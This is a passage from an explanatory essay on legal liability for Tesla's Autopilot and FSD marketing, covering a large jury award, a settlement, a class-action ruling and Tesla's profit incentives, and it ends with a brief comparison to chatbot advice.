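The amount may still fall. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the total to about $172 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced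 driving systems failed in March, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

A later case was more directly about marketing. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck after about 12 minutes on Autopilot. The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla's advertising led him to believe the car would drive itself, while Tesla blamed him for ignoring its warnings. The judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims based on Musk's statements to proceed. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The settlement avoided a trial that might have revealed more about how he came to trust the car.

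Buyers who have lost money but not been hurt face a different obstacle, because courts may not let them sue together. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of California customers could not bring a joint case against Tesla over its self-driving claims, because there were too many individual questions about what each had seen before buying. The court did not decide whether the claims were false, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If the decision stands, joint cases will be hardest to bring when buyers learned about a product from many different sources, as people in user communities do, and few customers will pay a lawyer to sue individually over the price of software.

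### Why companies may not want to correct it

The people best placed to correct overconfidence often profit from it. Musk's pay depends partly on Tesla meeting growth targets, including 10 million active FSD subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). At $99 a month, they would bring in about $11.9 billion a year. Enthusiastic owners' videos help sell subscriptions at no cost to Tesla, while a published list of failures might put buyers off.

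Companies can argue that overpromising costs them money too. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in the Miami case, then lost and faced a judgment four times as large (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of cars lacked the hardware to drive without supervision and outlined remedies for customers, which will probably be expensive, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Customers who feel deceived may also cancel their subscriptions and warn others.

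These costs come late and unpredictably. The Miami jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and $243 million is only about a week of revenue at Musk's subscription target. Many similar verdicts would put more pressure on Tesla. A chatbot company may face even less pressure, because a user who follows bad advice often can't prove that it caused the harm, or never finds out that the advice was wrong.
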